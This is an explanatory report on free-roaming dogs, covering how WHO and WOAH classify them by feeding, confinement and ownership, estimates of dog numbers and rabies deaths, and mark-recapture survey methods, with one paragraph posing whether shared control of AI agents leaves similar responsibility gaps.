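# Owned, community-owned and unowned free-roaming dogs: degrees of control, and whether shared AI agents compare

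## What free-roaming dogs are and why governments try to control them

A free-roaming dog is any dog, owned or not, that no one is directly supervising or controlling at the time. These dogs live almost everywhere people do, and in large numbers in the towns and villages of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Many have a home to return to, others live on handouts or rubbish, and some avoid people altogether. Dogs transmit nearly all human rabies, and roaming dogs also bite, cause road accidents and kill wildlife and livestock, so governments have long tried to vaccinate, sterilise, shelter or kill them.

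The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), an intergovernmental body that sets veterinary standards, has replaced the older word "stray" with "free-roaming" in its international code. The new term covers any dog that is roaming without restriction, whether or not somebody owns it (WOAH, 2026). A pet that leaves the yard at eight in the morning and comes home at six in the evening is therefore free-roaming for only those ten hours. *The Effectiveness of Dog Population Management* (Smith, Hartmann and colleagues, 2019) also separates ownership from roaming. Under its scheme, a dog in a shelter is unowned but cannot roam, while a farmer's dog may have an owner and roam all day.

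### How many there are

Nobody has counted the world's dogs, but published estimates mostly range from about 700 million to about 1 billion, and most of the organisations that publish them estimate that 70 to 75 per cent roam freely. Smith and colleagues give roughly 700 million dogs, three quarters of them roaming, and WOAH's *Stepping up dog population management to achieve rabies elimination* gives nearly the same figures. *Free-roaming dog population surveys*, from the animal-protection charity Humane World for Animals, gives 1 billion dogs, 70 to 75 per cent of them roaming. These estimates imply roughly 500 to 750 million free-roaming dogs.

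The higher total comes largely from the zoologist Matthew Gompper, who combined hundreds of local estimates in *One billion dogs?* and extrapolated them across much larger regions to reach 986,913,500. He calls this figure "undoubtedly inexact" and says the true number may be from ten per cent below a billion to twenty per cent above it, a range of 300 million dogs. Extrapolation is risky because the number of dogs per person varies so much from place to place. In *Dog population management*, Hiby, Hiby and Serpell (2016) cite one dog for every 1.1 people in a Philippine study and one for every 45 in a Zambian one, with most populations between one dog for every three people and one for every ten. Within that usual range, a country of 100 million people could have between 10 million and 33 million dogs.

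The roaming share is even less certain. *Global Dog Populations*, from the animal-welfare organisation WellBeing International, puts the total at about 800 million but counts only around 300 million "street dogs", or 35 to 40 per cent. Much of the disagreement may come from how dogs are classified. WellBeing International classes each dog as either private or street, but acknowledges that private dogs which roam for part of the day blur the line. The introduction to *Direct Observation of Dog Density and Composition during Street Counts*, a study of survey methods, reports that owners left 68.5 per cent of dogs unconfined for at least part of the day in Todos Santos, Guatemala, 37 per cent in Iringa, Tanzania, and between 27 and 67 per cent in towns of the Coquimbo region of Chile. All of these dogs are free-roaming under the definition used here, so 35 to 40 per cent is best read as a minimum.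 Smith and colleagues took the 75 per cent figure from earlier literature rather than measuring it, and agreement between organisations that quote the same literature is weak confirmation.

Local densities are easier to picture. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate of 719 dogs per square kilometre in Maharashtra, India.

### Rabies

Rabies is a viral disease of the nervous system that passes to people mainly through bites and scratches. It is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, but post-exposure prophylaxis, a course of treatment that includes vaccine, can prevent it before then. In its *Weekly Epidemiological Record*, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2026) attributes up to 99 per cent of human cases to dogs. It reports that more than 95 per cent of deaths from dog-mediated rabies occur in Africa and Asia, and that children and rural communities are most affected. WHO, WOAH and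 their partners aim to end these deaths by 2030.

The usual estimate is that rabies kills 59,000 people a year. WHO still gives this figure, but only as the most cited estimate, and adds that the true burden is uncertain. *Estimating total human deaths from rabies* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the number to a model that Hampson and colleagues published in 2015, using data from 2000 to 2014. The model multiplies the number of people bitten by dogs by the probabilities that the dog had rabies, that the victim went untreated, and that an untreated victim developed the disease. The places with the most rabies keep the fewest records, so modellers often borrow values from other regions or years, and an error in any value carries through to the total.

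Other estimates are much higher or much lower. *Global Rabies*, from the US public health agency CDC, gives 70,000 deaths a year. *Reported Number of Human Rabies Deaths*, from WHO's Western Pacific office, repeats the 59,000 figure but says it is likely to be "a gross underestimate". *Disparities in Global Rabies Burden from GBD 2021* (Yang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Global Burden of Disease study, a standing project to estimate illness and death in every country. It reports 10,181 cases in 2021, with an uncertainty interval from about 6,100 to 14,300, down from 22,035 in 1990. Nearly everyone who develops rabies dies of it, so cases and deaths should be almost equal.

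Kim and colleagues used organ donors to estimate how many rabies deaths go undiagnosed. Occasionally a patient dies of unrecognised rabies, surgeons transplant the organs or tissue, and doctors discover the disease only when a recipient falls ill. China recorded four such donors between 2015 and 2024. Assuming that rabies is as common among donors as among other people who die, Kim and colleagues estimated that China had diagnosed only 28.7 per cent of its rabies deaths, and that 581 people died there in 2024, compared with 167 in official reports. India had no such donor on record, so the method gave only an upper bound of 2,227 deaths in 2023. If that bound is about right, a world total of 59,000 would require very large numbers of deaths elsewhere. But the bound may be too low, because poor villagers are probably more likely to die of rabies and less likely to become donors.

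The case for acting holds whichever estimate is right, because even the lowest puts deaths from rabies, a preventable disease, at thousands a year. WOAH regards vaccinating dogs as the most efficient way to eliminate it. Roaming dogs matter most for rabies control because they meet more dogs. *Estimation of free-roaming dog populations using Google Street View*, a study of counting methods set in Peru, suggests in its introduction that they may account for most transmission.

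### Bites, roads, wildlife and the dogs themselves

WHO's *Animal bites* (2024) reports that dogs, rabid or not, cause tens of millions of bite injuries a year, though it notes that no global estimate of incidence exists. Children make up the largest share of victims and are more likely than adults to be bitten on the head and neck. In Arequipa, the Peruvian city where the Street View study was done, dogs bite up to 14 per cent of adults every year. Roaming dogs do not cause all bites. WHO reports that dogs bite about 4.5 million people a year in the United States, where, according to WellBeing International, street dogs are now very rare.

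Roaming affects what happens after a dog bites someone. WHO recommends confining the dog and observing it daily for ten days under a veterinarian's supervision, and the victim's rabies treatment depends partly on whether the dog has been vaccinated. Both steps require someone who can produce the dog and knows its history.

Road accidents are on every official list of reasons for controlling free-roaming dogs, including the one in the *Terrestrial Animal Health Code*, WOAH's international standard. Smith and colleagues also include them in their review of the harms these dogs cause. Neither the Code nor the review gives a global count of these accidents.

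Smith and colleagues cite estimates that dogs have contributed to the extinction of 11 vertebrate species and threaten at least 188 more, though the research behind these figures is patchy. A literature search for *A review of the interactions between free-roaming domestic dogs and wildlife* found only 69 peer-reviewed studies. Dogs kill wild animals, compete with them for food, and interbreed with wolves and dingoes. They also pass on diseases, including rabies, to endangered relatives such as the Ethiopian wolf. Gompper notes that most dogs are poor hunters and could not live by hunting, but he worries that occasional kills add up across a billion dogs. Livestock losses are a more immediate grievance for farmers. Smith and colleagues quote a figure of more than 620 million dollars a year for the United States. Elsewhere, herders often blame wolves or snow leopards for sheep that dogs have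 killed, which hurts conservation.

The dogs' welfare is also a concern. Around 49 per cent of free-roaming dogs in India are emaciated, according to research that Smith and colleagues cite, and unowned dogs in particular go without vaccines or treatment for parasites. Cars injure the dogs, and some residents abuse them. WOAH holds that people have an ethical duty to look after dogs' health and welfare, even when no one owns them, because dogs are a domesticated species and depend on people.

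These reasons can lead to different policies. A health ministry may accept many dogs on the streets if they are vaccinated, whereas the warden of a nature reserve wants no dogs there at all. Residents may want the barking to stop but still object if the council poisons the dog they feed. In many countries, local authorities have to reconcile these aims, as they carry out the programmes and enforce the rules on registration, leashes and abandonment.

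### Terms used in control programmes

A few terms recur in everything that follows.

Vaccination coverage is the share of all dogs in an area that are vaccinated at a given time; for rabies the usual target is 70 per cent. Population turnover is the rate at which dogs die or leave and new ones replace them. Turnover lowers coverage even if the number of dogs stays the same, because unvaccinated puppies replace vaccinated dogs that die. Accessibility means whether somebody can bring, hold or catch a dog so that a vaccinator or vet can treat it.

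Culling means killing dogs to reduce their number. Catch-neuter-return means catching roaming dogs, sterilising them, usually vaccinating them, and releasing them in the same place. Smith and colleagues call much the same procedure "catch-neuter-release", and WOAH calls it "Catch, Neuter, Vaccinate and Return".

### Three dogs on one street

Three free-roaming dogs might share a market street. A brown bitch belongs to a nearby family, who let her out after breakfast and call her in at dusk. A yellow male sleeps outside the butcher's. The butcher gives him scraps, the tea seller gives him rice, and a woman who sells phone cards gives him water and the remains of her lunch, but none of them would say he was theirs. A thin black dog looks for food in the town's rubbish at the far end of the street and runs if anyone comes close.

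A visitor would call the three dogs strays, though residents may know better. *Dog Ecology and Demographics in Several Areas in the Philippines* reports that ownership is usually hard to tell by looking, and that surveyors, too, often mistake owned dogs that roam for unowned ones.

Suppose a vaccination team arrives. The family can bring the brown bitch on a rope if they hear about the clinic and somebody is home to take her. The yellow dog will let the butcher hold him while a vet gives the injection, but nobody may think to walk him to the clinic, and nobody will keep his certificate. The team needs a net and people who know how to use it to catch the black dog.

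If a sterilisation team picks up the brown bitch, it may neuter a pet against her owners' wishes, which Smith and colleagues report has caused conflict in real programmes. If the team treats only the black dog at the dump, the bitch may have a litter that her family does not want, and the puppies end up on the street. Elly Hiby, who chaired the group that revised WOAH's standard on dog populations, calls owned dogs a really significant source of future free-roaming dogs. Clearing the rubbish, which WOAH also lists among the matters to regulate, would take away the black dog's food but make little difference to a pet that eats at home.

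If the yellow dog bites a schoolchild, someone has to confine him for ten days, find out whether he has been vaccinated and perhaps pay for the child's treatment. Under WOAH's code, whoever takes on ownership of a dog has duties of care towards it and any offspring, for the dog's whole life or until another owner takes over. The butcher never took on ownership, since he and two of his neighbours only fed the dog.

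### The question about AI agents

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions over many steps with limited supervision, such as using websites, accounts or code. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and can change or stop it. When several people fund, host or maintain one agent, each may control part of it while none accepts full responsibility for what it does, much like the three traders who keep the yellow dog alive. Does partial, shared control leave the same kinds of gaps with agents as it does with dogs?

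## How dogs are classified by feeding, confinement and ownership

Health and veterinary bodies have been classifying dogs for about forty years and still do not agree on a list of types. A dog that hangs around outside a butcher's shop is a neighbourhood dog under the oldest scheme in common use, was a stray with no owner under the 2009 veterinary standard, and is a free-roaming dog like any other under the 2022 standard. The schemes use different criteria, so a label that helps a vaccinator may be useless to someone modelling how rabies spreads.

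### Dependence and restriction

The oldest scheme came from a WHO consultation on dog ecology and rabies in 1988. It graded dogs by dependence, meaning how much of their food and shelter people provide, and by restriction, meaning how far people limit their movements. Combining the two gave four types:

- A restricted dog depends fully on people, who keep it shut in or supervised.
- A family dog depends fully on people, who let it out alone for part of the time.
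- A neighbourhood dog depends partly on people and roams for some or all of the day.
- A feral dog depends on nobody and roams all the time.

In 1990, WHO and the World Society for the Protection of Animals (now World Animal Protection) adopted the same types in their joint guidelines on managing dog populations.

The scheme leaves out ownership, so a surveyor in the street can quickly classify a dog as a neighbourhood dog without finding out whether anyone considers it theirs. This also makes "family dog" a loose name, since a dog that a factory feeds and lets out in the afternoons could count as one.

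Dependence on people is hard to judge for a dog like the black one at the dump, which nobody feeds but which gets most of its food from kitchen waste. Taylor, Wallace and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Dog Population Management in Rabies Elimination*, a review of the options for rabies programmes, write that dog populations depend on people for food directly or indirectly, and give open rubbish dumps as their example of indirect dependence. Hiby (2023), in *The humane management of dog populations and the contribution to rabies elimination*, observes that roaming dogs gather in human settlements and mostly rely on them even when they have no formally recognised owner. Hardly any town dog is feral in the 1988 sense if eating rubbish counts as dependence, but if it doesn't, every dog at the dump is feral, including the ones that were pets last year.

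The International Companion Animal Management Coalition (ICAM), a group of animal-welfare organisations, used a simpler definition in its 2007 guidance. It called a dog free-roaming if the dog was not under direct control at the time or had no physical barrier around it. The definition covered dogs with and without owners, regardless of how much they depended on people.

### From "stray" to "free-roaming"

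In 2009, WOAH, then known as the OIE, adopted its first standard on the subject, *Guidelines on Stray Dog Population Control*. It defined a stray as any dog "not under direct control by a person or not prevented from roaming", and listed three types: an owned dog roaming at a particular time, a roaming dog with no owner, and a feral dog, meaning a domestic dog that had gone back to the wild and no longer depended directly on people to reproduce.

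Later versions dropped the words about reproduction and defined a feral dog as one that did not depend directly on people at all. A bitch that takes scraps from a café but raises her puppies in a culvert without human help could be feral under the 2009 wording but not under the later one. The types also overlapped, since a feral dog has no owner either.

The standard allowed for shared ownership, but only in its definitions. OIE's *Stray dog population control*, a later edition of the same chapter, defined a "person" to include more than one individual, the members of a household, or an organisation. The three traders could therefore have owned the yellow dog together, and a temple or a charity could have owned fifty dogs. For dogs that were sterilised and released, the chapter also recommended a permanent mark or microchip, partly because this would identify "a level of 'ownership'" by whoever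 had carried out the operation. A charity that caught the black dog, neutered it and put it back by the dump would have become something like its owner.

In 2019 the OIE convened a small group of experts to rewrite the chapter to fit the 2030 target for rabies. The standards commission overseeing the group asked for a detailed justification for dropping the word "stray", which the group gave in its report, OIE (2020). In the United Kingdom a stray is an owned dog that has got lost, whereas in Bhutan it is a dog with no owner, so people make different assumptions about what to do with one. A British dog warden who picks up a stray looks for its owner, but a Bhutanese official using the local sense of the word would have nobody to look for. The group preferred "free-roaming" because it describes what a dog is doing without implying whether anyone owns it. WHO had already used the term at its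 2018 expert consultation on rabies.

Village households beside a nature reserve in western Bhutan sort dogs into *gokhi*, *changkhi* and *shakhi*, which roughly correspond to pets, strays and feral dogs.

The group also proposed changing the title from "stray dog population control" to "dog population management". It argued that the old title encouraged officials to think they only had to deal with dogs already on the street. That overlooked the homes many of them come from and the fact that a dog can move from one category to another during its life. One of the brown bitch's puppies might be born in a yard, live on the street for a year after her family abandons it, and end up in somebody else's yard. *Global veterinary body gives support for humane dog population management* (2022), a commentary from the International Coalition for Animal Welfare (ICFAW), which had sent comments on the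 draft, makes the same case more bluntly and calls the older approach "somewhat myopic".

One objection to the draft was that the changes would "dilute the focus on stray dogs". In its next report, OIE (2021), the group replied that the wider scope would address strays and also improve ownership, because owned dogs live alongside strays and add to their number. This reply is convincing about where strays come from, but less so about which dogs should take priority. A council with a pack of ownerless dogs at its bus station now has a term that also covers every pet out unsupervised, so it will have to specify which dogs it means.

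The group replaced the word "stray" in its 2020 draft but kept the three types. In 2021 it removed the types too, so the definition covered any dog, owned or unowned, "without direct human supervision or control". It also deleted "feral" from an example about environmental agencies and feral dogs in national parks, because the agency would have to act whoever owned the dogs. In the list of sources of roaming dogs, it changed "unowned dogs that reproduce" to "unowned dogs that roam freely and reproduce", since an unowned dog in a shelter does not add to the number on the street. The group accepted a suggestion that programmes should track how many owned dogs become free-roaming, but warned that this may be difficult to measure.

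The standards commission agreed to the new definition because it covered all categories of dogs, according to the record of its September meeting (OIE, 2021). A marked-up version in OIE's *Glossary* then added the words "including feral dogs". Member countries voted to adopt the revised chapter on 26 May 2022. *Introduction to the WOAH TAHC Chapter 7.7 on dog population management*, a set of training slides by the official who chaired the drafting group in 2020 (Dalla Villa, 2025), includes those words in the definition.

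The new definition is clearer than the old one but distinguishes fewer kinds of dog. It only separates dogs that are roaming from dogs that are not, so telling the yellow dog from the brown bitch requires another scheme. WOAH's revised chapter also drops the old definition of "person". It defines only two terms, "rabies" and "Dog Population Management programme", so it no longer states that several people can own a dog together.

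The World Veterinary Association's *Managing Free-Roaming Dogs* (2024) still defines free-roaming dogs with a list: lost or abandoned pets, owned dogs whose owners deliberately let them roam, and feral dogs. If the yellow dog was born behind the market, he fits none of these categories. He has never had an owner, and a dog that eats from three people's hands is hardly feral.

### Confinement and ownership as separate scales

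Taylor and colleagues wrote their review while the 2009 definition was still in force. They list eleven names in use for dogs, including village dog, neighbourhood dog, unwanted dog and semi-owned dog, and conclude that such names often do not help anyone plan a programme. They think the only two facts about how people keep a dog that matter much for disease control are whether anyone confines it and whether anyone owns it.

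On the scale of confinement, a confined dog is under its owner's control at all times, usually inside a home or walled compound and on a leash outside it. A partially free-roaming dog spends part of the time behind a wall and part of it loose. A fully free-roaming dog is never behind a wall. Ownership depends on what people say. A dog is family-owned if one person or family says it is their property or claims a right over it, and community-owned if more than one does. A dog is unowned if nobody in the community claims it, although the community may accept, tolerate or despise it.

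Three grades on each scale make nine combinations. Taylor and colleagues put five of them in a table, with ratings for each and advice on which programmes suit it. The rating for rabies risk, which assumes that the dog is unvaccinated, is low for a confined dog, moderate for one that roams part of the time and high for one that roams all the time. Dogs that roam all the time get the same high rating whether or not they have an owner.

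Dogs' dependence on people and communities' acceptance of them follow ownership more closely. A family dog depends fully on people if it is confined, fully or partly if it roams part of the time, and partly if it roams all the time. Community-owned dogs also depend partly on people. Communities readily accept all of these dogs. Taylor and colleagues rate unowned dogs as independent of people and say that acceptance of them varies but is lower.

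The paper's advice on programmes depends mostly on ownership. For family-owned dogs, programmes should encourage owners to look after their dogs responsibly and should not try to reduce the number of dogs. Sterilisation at a fixed clinic is a "maybe" for these dogs. Catch-neuter-return is a "no" for those that are confined and a "maybe" for those that roam, subject to the owner's consent where needed. For unowned dogs, programmes should usually try to reduce numbers and should use catch-neuter-return. A fixed clinic is no use because nobody will bring these dogs in, and teaching responsible ownership makes sense only where many people abandon dogs.

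For community-owned dogs the table has "maybe" against all four programmes.

Separate scales show why health officials and sterilisation teams can disagree about the same dog. Officials worried about rabies should care most about how much it roams, while a team arranging an operation needs to know who can consent to the surgery. A single list from "pet" to "feral" obscures this difference by implying that the more loosely a dog is owned, the more dangerous it is. With separate scales, a family's unvaccinated dog that is out all day and night is rated a higher risk than an equally unvaccinated dog that several households share and lock up after dark.

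That last dog, however, has no row in the table. Taylor and colleagues list community-owned dogs only as roaming all the time, though stallholders who share a dog may well shut it inside the market at night to guard the stock. They also write that unowned dogs are never confined, which overlooks dogs in shelters. The ratings are based on expert judgement rather than measurements, and rating ownerless dogs as independent does not fit the review's own statement that dog populations live on food from people, directly or indirectly. Nobody claims the yellow dog, for example, so he belongs in the row for dogs with no owner, where he is rated independent and less accepted, although three people feed him every day and seem fond of him.

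An accurate count of the dogs in every row is not enough to choose a programme, because the remedy also depends on where the ownerless dogs come from. Taylor and colleagues consider several sources. If owners are dumping puppies, the town should provide education, laws and a sterilisation clinic that owners can reach. If breeders are dumping unsold animals, it should regulate breeders. If puppies are being born on the street, it should sterilise and release street dogs. Where plenty of food is lying about, the town may have to reduce it before other measures will work.

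### Four questions about one dog

The yellow dog is hard to classify because feeding, confining, claiming and handling are different things, and the schemes combine some of them. WHO's 1988 scheme combined feeding with confinement, and the OIE's three types combined claiming with dependence. Taylor and colleagues separate confinement from ownership, but cover feeding only in a column on dependence. Access to dogs may be almost all that matters to a vaccinator. Taylor and colleagues mention it as something planners should assess, but neither of their scales includes it.

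Here are five dogs, with the four questions answered separately for each. The dogs are invented, but ones like them are common enough. The first is a guard dog chained in a builder's yard. The next three are the dogs from the market street. The last lives in the grounds of a Buddhist temple in Thailand, where monks put out leftover rice for the dogs every morning but would not call any of them their own.

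| Dog | Who feeds it | Who confines it | Who claims it | Who can handle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard dog | The builder | The builder, day and night | The builder | Only the night watchman |
| Brown bitch | Her family | Her family, at night | Her family | Anyone in the family |
| Yellow dog | Three traders | Nobody | Nobody | The butcher |
| Black dog | Nobody, except through rubbish | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody without a net |
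| Temple dog | Monks and visitors | Nobody | Nobody | One or two of the monks, perhaps |

The brown bitch is easy to classify because one household is the answer to all four questions. For other dogs, the answers can differ. The guard dog has an undisputed owner and never leaves the yard, but the builder cannot hold him still for an injection, so a vaccinator who calls while the watchman is away will have to come back. In a shelter, the staff feed, confine and handle a dog that nobody owns.

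The bottom three rows have the same answers under "confines" and "claims", so all these dogs count as unowned and fully free-roaming on the two scales of Taylor and colleagues. But a sterilisation team would have to catch them in very different ways. It can ask the butcher to hold the yellow dog but has to net the black one. At the temple, somebody can probably coax a few of the dogs into a crate if the abbot agrees to the visit.

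People also cannot always handle the dogs they feed. A dog may take rice from a monk every morning for years and still bolt when he reaches for its neck. The last entry in the table therefore includes "perhaps", and a survey that covers only who feeds the dogs is not enough for a vaccination team to work out how many it will be able to catch.

If the abbot tells a surveyor that the dogs belong to the temple, they become owned dogs under the OIE's old definition of a person, which allows an organisation to own a dog. On the scales of Taylor and colleagues, they might count as family-owned if the temple is a single claimant, or as community-owned if each monk speaks for himself. Either way the advice changes, even though the dogs still eat the same rice and sleep under the same roof. In the table, catch-neuter-return goes from "yes" to "maybe", with consent as a possible condition, and reducing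 the number of dogs goes from "usually yes" to "maybe" or "no".

### Feeding a dog without claiming it

Semi-ownership means feeding or caring for an animal without claiming it or accepting an owner's duties. The traders are semi-owners of the yellow dog, and the monks are semi-owners of the temple dogs. Semi-owners can have good reasons not to become owners. Taylor and colleagues note that Buddhist communities regard feeding stray animals as a selfless act of kindness and generosity, and that changing the habit may be extremely difficult. Someone who feeds dogs as an act of merit may never have thought of owning one.

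Semi-ownership is easily confused with community ownership, partly because "ownership" involves both rights and duties. An owner may have the right to object when a team takes the dog away to be sterilised, and a duty to have it vaccinated or to keep it from biting the neighbours. Taylor and colleagues define an owner in terms of rights, as somebody who claims the dog or a right over it. The OIE's 2009 standard based its definition of *responsible* ownership on duties: a responsible owner "accepts and commits to perform various duties" towards the dog and the people around it.

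Claiming ownership of a dog and taking responsibility for it don't always go together. A family may be furious when a charity neuters its dog, yet never have paid for an injection. The charity may vaccinate the same dogs every year and insist that it owns none of them. As far as anyone knows, the traders have neither claimed ownership of the dogs nor taken responsibility for them.

Taylor and colleagues seem to use "community ownership" in both senses. Their definition requires several people to claim the dog, but they write that in practice there may be some shared responsibility for feeding, which frequently does not extend to the full duties of an owner. This is close to semi-ownership. If they are right about the practice, many community-owned dogs have several people who might object to an operation but nobody who will arrange one. That probably explains the "maybes" better than any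 doubt about the dogs does.

Veterinary bodies disagree about feeding. WVA lists feeding strays, abandoning dogs and letting them roam among the causes of growing numbers. Hiby considers roaming dogs' closeness to people an advantage as well, because a public that knows the signs of rabies will notice a sick dog and can report it. Both may be right, since the tea seller who keeps the yellow dog alive, and perhaps helps him to father more dogs, is also the person most likely to see that he has stopped eating or begun to snap at people.

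### Who counts as an owner, and the "percentage owned"

The phrase "community dog" has two opposite meanings. For Taylor and colleagues, a community-owned dog is one with more than one owner. Elsewhere, "community dog" means a dog that lives among people but has no owner. India's 2023 rules on sterilising street dogs, for instance, use "community animal" for one that no person or organisation has claimed. Readers of a survey that uses the phrase need to find out which meaning is intended before they interpret the results.

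The choice can change a city's figures substantially. In a hypothetical city of 1,000 dogs, single households own 600, several people look after another 250, and nobody looks after the remaining 150. A surveyor who asks finds that two or more households claim each of 100 shared dogs, and that people feed the other 150 shared dogs without claiming them. The surveyor could then defend at least four figures for the share of dogs with owners.

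| How the surveyor treats the 250 shared dogs | Dogs with owners | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Counts all of them as owned | 850 of 1,000 | 85% |
| Leaves them out | 600 of 750 | 80% |
| Counts them as owned only if somebody claims them | 700 of 1,000 | 70% |
| Counts all of them as unowned | 600 of 1,000 | 60% |

The highest and lowest figures differ by 25 percentage points, which is the share of dogs in the middle group. The definition hardly matters in a suburb where nearly every dog lives behind a fence, but it matters most in towns with many yellow dogs, which is also where officials most want the answer.

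Some surveys cover only roaming dogs, which widens the range further. If households keep 300 of their 600 dogs shut in, 700 dogs roam the city. Owned dogs make up 79 per cent of these if all the shared dogs count as owned, and 43 per cent if none do. A journalist could therefore cite a sound survey to report either that most of the city's roaming dogs have owners or that most do not.

Taylor and colleagues write that in most places where researchers have looked, the majority of dogs, even roaming ones, have identifiable owners, who may be individuals or community groups. The claim partly depends on including community groups, a detail that is easily lost when the sentence is quoted. Someone who counts only single households as owners might reach a lower figure, and in some towns might not find a majority.

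The method used to count dogs can unintentionally determine how they are classified. Taylor and colleagues warn that registers are very unlikely to include unowned dogs or those "more loosely owned by the community", so a count based on a register will probably miss shared dogs. A door-to-door survey may count a shared dog several times if several households report it as theirs, or not at all if each household says it belongs to a neighbour.

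A vaccination campaign can miss its target if officials guess wrong about who will bring the dogs. Suppose officials in the imaginary city are aiming for the usual 70 per cent coverage. They read that 85 per cent of its dogs have owners and decide that clinics will be enough, since owners can bring their dogs. Even if every household brings its own dogs, nobody brings a shared dog because nobody thinks it is their job. The clinics then vaccinate 600 of the city's 1,000 dogs, or 60 per cent. To reach the target, officials also need to vaccinate 100 of the 250 shared dogs, so they have to know who can hold them.

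Officials who read the figure of 60 per cent could make the opposite mistake and hire catchers for all 400 of the other dogs. The people who feed the shared dogs could hold 200 of these at the roadside, so catchers would be needed only for the remaining 200. Surveyors could prevent both errors with little extra work by reporting shared dogs as a separate group and asking the people who feed them whether they can hold each dog.

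## Counting owned and ownerless dogs

Surveyors in a real city, unlike the imaginary one with 1,000 dogs, do not know at the start how many dogs there are or who looks after them. If they count dogs in the street, they cannot tell which ones have owners, and if they go from door to door, they hear only about the dogs that people claim. Researchers therefore combine the two methods, and their estimate of the number of ownerless dogs depends heavily on how they do so.

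### What each survey misses

Humane World for Animals has its surveyors follow a fixed route at least twice and record each dog's sex, health, location and whether it is sterilised. These records don't show who owns the dog, and the surveyors would not see a guard dog kept in a builder's yard.

Even careful household surveys have the opposite fault, because they miss dogs that nobody claims. Dizon, Saito and colleagues (2022), in *Household survey on owned dog population and rabies knowledge*, mapped all 9,173 households in six communities in Bulacan, a crowded Philippine province north of Manila, and interviewed 727 of them. They found 878 dogs, or one for every 3.7 people, whereas the national rabies programme assumes one for every ten. But they counted only owned dogs, meaning those a person claimed responsibility for, so they would have missed the yellow dog. They left out strays partly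 for lack of time and partly because they were unsure how to count them.

A fuller survey has up to four parts, usually within a few days of a vaccination campaign:

1. Vaccinators mark every dog they inject, with paint or a collar.
2. Interviewers ask households how many dogs they have, whether each one roams, and whether it has been to the vaccinator.
3. Observers walk or drive along set routes, called transects, and record every dog they see and whether it has a mark.
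4. The observers repeat the route and note which dogs they have seen before.

Repeat sightings help estimate how many dogs the observers missed. The marks and interviews help work out how many of the dogs have no owner.

### Estimating the dogs nobody saw

Suppose that half the dogs observers meet on the second day are ones they also saw on the first. The first day's walk then probably found about half of all the dogs, so the total is about twice the first day's count. In symbols, the estimate is n1 × n2 / m, where n1 and n2 are the numbers of dogs seen on each day and m is the number seen on both. This version tends to run too high when there are few repeats, and it fails altogether when there are none. Researchers therefore usually prefer a correction that Chapman published in 1951:

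N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Swedberg, Siddiqi and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing rabies herd immunity*, used it in two cities and two less crowded districts of Bangladesh, where they surveyed dogs after vaccination campaigns in 2018. Pairs of surveyors walked the same routes on two consecutive days and told dogs apart by their appearance and location. Across all the sites they recorded 2,056 dogs on the first day and 1,946 on the second, of which 930 were repeats. Putting the pooled counts into the formula gives

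N = (2,057 × 1,947) / 931 − 1 ≈ 4,301

The surveyors saw 3,072 different dogs, so they would have missed about 1,230 dogs near the routes on both days. The usual variance formula for this estimator, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)], gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4,150 to 4,450 for the total number of dogs near the routes. That range allows only for chance variation in which dogs turned up.

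The pooled figure is only illustrative, because it treats four very different places as one and includes only the dogs near the routes. The routes covered 8.3 per cent of the study area and under a fifth of its people. Swedberg and colleagues worked with 12 separate zones and scaled up to the whole population. They estimated a total of 37,869 dogs, including those that never leave home, or one dog for every 67 people.

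Scaling up by land area instead of by human population gave an estimate of 58,631 dogs. In densely built Chittagong, the two methods gave almost the same result, 9,358 dogs by population and 9,410 by area. In Sreepur, a mostly open district of more than 450 square kilometres, they gave 11,223 by population and 23,682 by area. Survey routes tend to follow paths and houses, where there are probably more dogs than in the fields, so the area-based estimates are likely too high in the countryside.

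The method needs many recaptures to give a precise estimate. *Spatial distribution and population dynamics of free-roaming (stray and semi-domiciled) dogs* reports a survey in the Brazilian city of Foz do Iguaçu in which 350 dogs were caught in the first of three rounds, and only 10 of them were caught again. The estimate was 1,273 dogs, with an interval from 468 to 2,078. A city that bought vaccine for 468 dogs would have less than a quarter of what it needed if there were actually 2,078.

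### How shy dogs and roaming pets distort the count

Chapman's formula assumes that the same dogs are present on both days, that each is equally easy to see, that being seen once does not change a dog's behaviour, and that surveyors recognise a dog they have already seen. None of these assumptions fully holds for street dogs.

Shy dogs make the estimate too low. Imagine 1,000 dogs, of which 600 are bold and have a 60 per cent chance of being seen on any day, while 400 are shy and have a 10 per cent chance. Surveyors would expect to see 400 dogs each day, and to see 220 of those on both days. The formula gives about 727, which is 273 too few, because nearly all the dogs seen twice are bold, and this makes the survey look more thorough than it was. Most of the missing dogs would be like the black one at the dump, so the survey would undercount dogs without owners the most.

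Pets cause a different problem because a family may let its dog out on Monday and keep it in on Tuesday, which removes a repeat sighting and raises the estimate. If families do this more or less at random, the formula estimates the number of dogs that use the street at some time, which is larger than the number there at any one moment. A pet that goes out only after the surveyors have gone home is left out of the estimate.

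Misidentifying dogs can matter as much. If the Bangladeshi surveyors had failed to recognise 100 of their 930 repeat sightings, the pooled estimate would have risen from 4,301 to about 4,820. Mistaking two similar brown dogs for one would have lowered it. Catchers with nets had also just worked many of the same streets, and dogs they netted that week may well have avoided strangers.

Some of these errors raise the estimates and others lower them, but they may not cancel out. Dizon and colleagues cite a systematic review of 26 surveys that included roaming dogs. The review found that many of the estimates had low validity.

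### Subtracting the owned dogs

In Bangladesh, Swedberg and colleagues subtracted the estimated number of owned roaming dogs from the estimate of all roaming dogs and classed the remainder as unowned. Interviewers followed the survey routes, visited every 40th household in the cities and every 16th in the outlying districts, and asked whether each dog always roamed, sometimes roamed or stayed confined. The researchers scaled up the answers to estimate how many owned dogs roamed in each place.

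| Site | Owned, roaming | Unowned | Owned, confined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanganj (city) | 48.8% | 40.7% | 10.5% |
| Chittagong (city) | 65.1% | 31.8% | 3.1% |
| Sreepur (outlying) | 74.9% | 19.2% | 5.9% |
| Meghna (outlying) | 79.4% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| All four sites | 63.5% | 29.7% | 6.8% |

Even in Narayanganj, slightly more than half of the roaming dogs had an owner, but the unowned share was far too large for a vaccination team to ignore.

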